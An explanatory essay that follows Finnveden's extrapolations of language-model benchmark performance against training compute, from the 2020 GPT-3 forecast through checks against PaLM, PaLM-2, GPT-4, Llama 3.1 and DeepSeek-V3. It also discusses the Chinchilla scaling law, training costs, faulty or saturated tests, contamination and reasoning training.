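Benchmark makers usually pay people to label examples with little context and no stake in the answer. On hard cases, these people interpret the question differently and disagree. The "human performance" score therefore partly reflects their disagreement, and it marks a noise ceiling above which a higher score doesn't indicate a better system. A model can match people by giving one of the plausible answers, without identifying what made the case difficult. T5, a Google model fine-tuned for each task, was already at about human level on SuperGLUE, and nothing transformative had followed.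 This objection applies to Finnveden's normalised scores because he had set their maximum about 5% above human performance. On a noisy test, gains near that maximum may measure agreement with arbitrary labels.

Finnveden agreed that a model would need much longer to beat people on every question anyone could devise, but did not think that was the right standard. People and machines have different strengths, so by the time a machine wins at everything, it will be far ahead at most things. Computers beat the best chess players in the 1990s, but teams of people and computers kept beating computers alone. Requiring computers to win in every situation would have put the date they surpassed people at chess at least 20 years too late.

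The researcher also doubted that benchmarks resemble jobs. A journalist has to decide what is news, choose whom to call, judge which sources to trust and answer for the result. Turning all that into questions with correct answers would be a research project in itself. Earlier benchmarks had already disappointed. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences marked up for grammar, programs now make fewer errors than the annotators are thought to have made, but they still lack a general understanding of grammar that they can use.

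Finnveden replied that few-shot testing makes this kind of failure less likely, because a model that sees only a few examples has to use skills that apply to many tasks, and those skills should carry over to new tasks of similar difficulty. The researcher accepted that few-shot solutions would be more general, but a short prompt never fully specifies a task. People fill the gaps from their understanding of what the speaker wants, while a language model fills them with whatever text would probably come next. That text can differ from what the speaker wants in unusual cases, where reliability matters most.

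Finnveden and the researcher disagreed most about how reliable a system has to be. The researcher argued that ordinary software depends on every component working exactly as specified, so a small error rate in one part can cause large failures elsewhere. A customer service system also has to look up records, change orders and follow company policy while keeping track of the conversation. Once a company has rebuilt its systems so that a model can do this, a web page might serve the customer just as well. Finnveden thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% was acceptable for all the jobs on his list. Someone who orders lunch every day would then get the wrong meal about once a year. He also guessed that, because the benchmarks are deliberately difficult, scoring 90% on them would mean at least 99% in ordinary use. The researcher disagreed because benchmark makers mostly choose tasks that are convenient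 to run and allow steady progress. Neither had data on how benchmark scores relate to error rates at work, which Finnveden's case for easy automation depends on.

By the end, Finnveden agreed that even a model with a million times GPT-3's compute could not do journalism, management or engineering as competently as a person, and that nobody would automate a job by describing it to a powerful model with ten examples. He also thought that automating small tasks would not be transformative. The internet had raised research productivity less than he would have expected, which suggested to him that time-saving tools must be extremely good and general to speed things up much. But he said his view of how fast AI was advancing would still change if he learned that models would nearly master dozens of benchmarks in 2022 instead of 2032.

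## How the forecasts compare with later models

The first check of the forecasts came in April 2022, when Google published test results for PaLM. Google trained the 540-billion-parameter model on 780 billion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much compute as GPT-3 took.

### PaLM

Google did not report a loss for PaLM that Finnveden could compare with GPT-3's. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, he inferred one from PaLM's size and training data using the Kaplan scaling laws, which give about 1.52. He then added PaLM's scores to the graph without refitting the sigmoids, which were based only on the eight GPT-3 models.

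SuperGLUE performance was above its forecast curve. ANLI, where only the largest GPT-3 model had done better than guessing, improved a great deal, though Finnveden found this unsurprising if scores follow a sigmoid. Common sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on trend. Cloze and completion, Winograd-style tests and question answering were below trend. The average across categories was almost exactly on trend, but he gave this little weight because counting every category equally is arbitrary.

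Finnveden also suspected that PaLM's results, though on trend, were worse than the trend implied after accounting for better training methods. The curves show what GPT-3's methods would achieve with more compute, but PaLM came out two years later and its developers said its methods were better. At the rate of efficiency gains Finnveden had thought possible in 2020, PaLM should have scored like a model trained using GPT-3's methods with 2.5 to 6 times as much compute.

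A second error may work in the other direction. The Kaplan formula gives GPT-3 a loss of about 1.66, somewhat lower than its measured loss. Finnveden placed GPT-3 by its measured loss but PaLM by the formula. If PaLM's loss was also higher than the formula predicts, he placed it too far along the axis and compared its performance with a prediction that was too high. We can't tell which error is larger without PaLM's measured loss.

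### The change to the Chinchilla law

DeepMind had published the Chinchilla law the month before, but Google had trained PaLM roughly as the Kaplan laws recommend. Finnveden adopted the new law in May 2023, in *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2023). The formula is

reducible loss = 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

For PaLM this gives

406.4 × (5.4 × 10¹¹)^(−0.34) + 410.7 × (7.8 × 10¹¹)^(−0.28) ≈ 0.042 + 0.192 = 0.234

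The first term is the loss that a larger model could remove. The second, the loss that more text could remove, makes up more than four fifths of PaLM's reducible loss. Google trained PaLM on 1.4 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule of thumb is about 20. By the same formula, a model with 84 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens would reach PaLM's loss with 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute Google used. On the new axis, which shows the compute an efficiently trained model would need, PaLM is about half an order of magnitude lower than before.

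Finnveden converted the GPT-3 models less directly, by taking each one's measured loss, working out the fewest parameters and tokens that would produce it under the Kaplan laws, and putting those numbers into the Chinchilla formula. He thought that using the models' real sizes and their 300 billion training tokens would probably overrate the small ones, because he doubted that OpenAI had used the right training settings to benefit from so much text. This choice changes the estimated compute by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself.

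On the new axis, the points were closer together and the curves were steeper. The average now reached 90% at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁸. The 10²⁸ figure comes from a refit Finnveden posted in the comments in April 2022, which included PaLM but still used the Kaplan laws, rather than from the 2020 forecast. Both fits used the same models, so the twentyfold drop comes from changing the scaling law, not from new test results.

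In 2022, a reader tried to estimate this effect by overlaying graphs from the Chinchilla paper, and got a hundredfold saving. Finnveden objected that his forecast already assumed the amount of text would have to grow faster than under the Kaplan law shown on the graph. The two laws' losses were also hard to compare, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how the model divides that text into tokens.

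The Chinchilla law lowered the compute estimate from Finnveden's benchmark forecast but raised the one from Cotra's brain-based model, because that model fixes the number of parameters first and the law calls for far more text per parameter. Finnveden reran his copy of Cotra's model with 21 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter network, instead of about 160 billion tokens, and let the amount of text grow in proportion to the network's size. The model's median compute estimate rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The two forecasts had seemed to support each other in 2020, but the correction moved their compute estimates nearly four orders of magnitude further apart.

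### PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Google kept the size of PaLM-2 secret, so Finnveden used leaked figures reported by CNBC of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb recommends about twice as much text for a model of that size. For a lower bound, he assumed that PaLM-2 was as good as an efficiently trained model with the same amount of text, which would have 180 billion parameters and take 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. For an upper bound, he assumed that it was as good as a 340-billion-parameter model trained on the recommended amount of text, which would take 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

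Google reported PaLM-2's scores with one worked example in the prompt, so Finnveden compared them with the one-shot scores of GPT-3 and PaLM, which are generally lower than their few-shot scores. The categories fell above and below the trend much as they had for PaLM. PaLM-2's average was slightly above the curve at the lower bound on compute and slightly below it at the upper bound. This showed no clear departure from the trend, but the 3.6-fold uncertainty in compute could easily hide a modest one.

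For GPT-4, Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and again assumed efficient training. OpenAI had reported results on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks in his earlier graphs. GPT-4 was above trend on ARC, on trend on HellaSwag, and below trend on WinoGrande and DROP. Its average across the four was on trend. Finnveden would have expected GPT-4 to do better than its raw compute implied, because of better algorithms and the extra training OpenAI gives its models after they learn to predict text. He therefore concluded that it might be slightly below trend, though he called this a "very noisy extrapolation".

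One reader inferred from the GPT-4 graph that 95% was less than two orders of magnitude away. Finnveden preferred the graph with many more benchmarks, where 90% was about one order of magnitude away and 95% was about three.

### A further check with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

The last post in Finnveden's list for the series, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, is from May 2023. Two later models can extend the comparison. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

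The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores for both as base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions or reason. DeepSeek tested them in the same way, and OpenAI had used ten of its tests for GPT-3. The table below is a new calculation from the published scores, not Finnveden's. It follows his method of normalising scores and averaging them within categories, with an assumed maximum of 99% for WinoGrande and 100% for the other tests.

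| Category and tests | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (TriviaQA, Natural Questions) | 51% | 62% | 61% |
| Reading comprehension (DROP, RACE-m, RACE-h) | 37% | 65% | 60% |
| Cloze and completion (HellaSwag) | 72% | 86% | 85% |
| Winograd-style (WinoGrande) | 57% | 72% | 71% |
| Common sense reasoning (PIQA, ARC Easy, ARC Challenge) | 54% | 88% | 87% |
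| Average of the five categories | 54% | 74% | 73% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

A sigmoid that starts from GPT-3's 54% and reaches 90% at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP roughly predicts scores of 82–84% for Llama and 69–76% for DeepSeek-V3, depending on where GPT-3 is placed on the axis. DeepSeek-V3 is close to the curve, and Llama is about ten points below the curve.

The shortfall is weak evidence against the forecast because the table covers only five of Finnveden's eleven categories. PaLM was already below trend on three of those five, and the table omits SuperGLUE, where PaLM was above trend. Natural Questions and TriviaQA also have many questions with more than one reasonable answer, so a maximum of 100% is probably too high for them.

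Llama and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same scores, although Meta used nearly twelve times as much compute to train Llama, so no single curve drawn against compute can fit both. They also have almost the same loss. DeepSeek measured loss in bits per byte of text, so that models with different tokens can be compared, and got 0.542 for Llama and 0.548 for its own model. Scores fall as loss rises for two other models in the same table. DeepSeek-V2 has a loss of 0.606 and averages 72% on the ten tests, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B has a loss of 0.638 and averages 68%.

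The four models rank in the same order by loss as by average score, which supports Finnveden's decision to fit scores to loss, though four models are a small sample. His conversion from loss to compute was less accurate, because better methods and data let DeepSeek reach nearly the same loss with a fraction of the compute.

Ranking the same four models by loss does not give their order on harder problems. Qwen2.5 has the highest loss and Llama the lowest, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5 gets 54.4% and Llama 49.0%. This fits Patel and colleagues' finding that loss poorly predicts scores on hard reasoning tests across models from different developers.

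More recent base models have gained little on the old tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model that took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Compared with the company's previous base model, it gains 0.5 points on DROP, 1.6 on HellaSwag, 2.3 on TriviaQA and 2.6 on WinoGrande. It gains 27 points on SimpleQA Verified and 36 on FACTS Parametric, two newer tests of factual knowledge. A forecaster using only the old benchmarks would see almost no progress between the two models.

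### What the largest training runs cost

None of the models in this comparison comes close to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at which Finnveden's revised average reaches 90%, but a run of that size is affordable. *LLMs4All* (2025) puts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million, for 55 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. That is about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 2.5 times as much as Finnveden assumed in 2020. At that price, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $850 million, slightly below the $1–10 billion he expected near-optimal scores to cost after improvements in hardware and software. The price covers only computing time, not salaries, failed experiments or the chips that a company buys but doesn't use for the final run.

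The largest companies have enough hardware to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run. In 2025 xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre with about 200,000 chips, nearly a hundred times as many as DeepSeek used. If each chip worked at the same rate as DeepSeek's, the run would take about 12 weeks. This is a rough estimate, because newer chips are faster and very large clusters are harder to run efficiently.

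### Missing, saturated and faulty tests

Leading developers now seldom publish scores on these benchmarks. Outsiders often can't measure the scores themselves, because scoring a base model on a multiple-choice test usually requires the probability it gives each answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that no model comparable to the 405-billion-parameter Llama could be scored this way, because their developers did not make those probabilities available. Epoch AI includes HellaSwag, WinoGrande, LAMBADA, ANLI and SuperGLUE in an index that combines 59 benchmarks, but relies on developers' own reports for all five.

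Those reports are hard to compare because developers ask the questions in different ways. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the Trinity base model scores 90.1% on HellaSwag and 83.3% on TriviaQA, slightly better than Llama. On ARC Challenge it scores only 65.4% with no worked examples, while Llama scores 95.3% with 25. A gap this large probably comes mostly from the format of the test. GPT-3's score of 51.5% may have understated its knowledge for the same reason, which would exaggerate the progress of every later model on ARC, including GPT-4.

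Some of the old tests no longer separate large models from small ones. On RACE, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model scores 54.3%, its 70-billion one 59.0% and its 405-billion one 58.1%. On WinoGrande, a model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) scores 86.5% with only 2.8 billion parameters active per token. That is higher than Llama's score and a point below GPT-4's.

Wrong answer keys can produce a plateau like this. If 5% of WinoGrande's listed answers were wrong, a model that always chose the right answer would score 95%, which normalises to 92%. If 10% were wrong, its normalised score would be 82%, and no amount of compute would get a model that answers correctly to 90%. Finnveden's sigmoids all rise towards 100%, so they would keep predicting gains that the test can't measure.

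Some newer benchmarks have error rates on that scale, though such rates are less well established for the older ones. Epoch AI found errors in about 40% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath, its own test of advanced mathematics, and now rescales the scores to allow for them. It also cites estimates that 5–10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, are faulty.

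Test questions that leak into the training text raise scores. Meta searched its training data for strings of eight tokens that also occur in the benchmarks. It classed 85% of HellaSwag as contaminated and estimated that this raised the 405-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 14 points. For PIQA, the figures were 55% and 8 points, and Meta found almost no contamination in WinoGrande. The HellaSwag estimate is probably too high, perhaps because questions that overlap with web text are easier. Subtracting 14 points would leave Llama below GPT-3. Still, a gain of a few points would matter near the top of the scale, where few errors remain.

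Finnveden suggested in 2022 that harder benchmarks would soon be more informative, and forecasters have since moved to them. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people predicted the best scores AI systems would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a set of computer security tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%. Short-range forecasts of benchmark scores can evidently still be quite good, though these covered a single year and respondents could use any evidence.

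### Reasoning training

A bigger change is that developers now improve models in ways that Finnveden's axis leaves out. The axis counts the compute used to train models to predict text. After that stage, developers use reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show accuracy on a mathematics competition rising from about 20% to 80% as the model uses a hundred times more compute per answer. The extra training behind o1 probably used only about 1% as much compute as its original training. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different scores, depending on their later training and how much compute they use per answer.

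Later training raises scores most on mathematics and much less on the tests from 2020. DeepSeek-V3's score on DROP rises from 89.0% to 91.6% after its later training, which included worked solutions from a reasoning model. Its score on MATH rises from 61.6% to 90.2% on a subset of the problems, though part of that gain may come from a different prompt.

Using base models removes most, but not all, of this problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3's original training text already contained a large amount of step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in it also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) describes developers deliberately training a small model on text generated by a larger one. The formula 6ND counts the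 compute used to train on that text but not the compute used to generate it, so it understates the compute behind such a model.

By 2025 it was hard to place a leading model on Finnveden's axis. GPT-4.5, then the best model without reasoning training, scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's combined index in February. GPT-5, when set to reason at length, scored 150.0 that August, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, so it's impossible to work out how much of the 12-point gain came from better text prediction and how much from reasoning.
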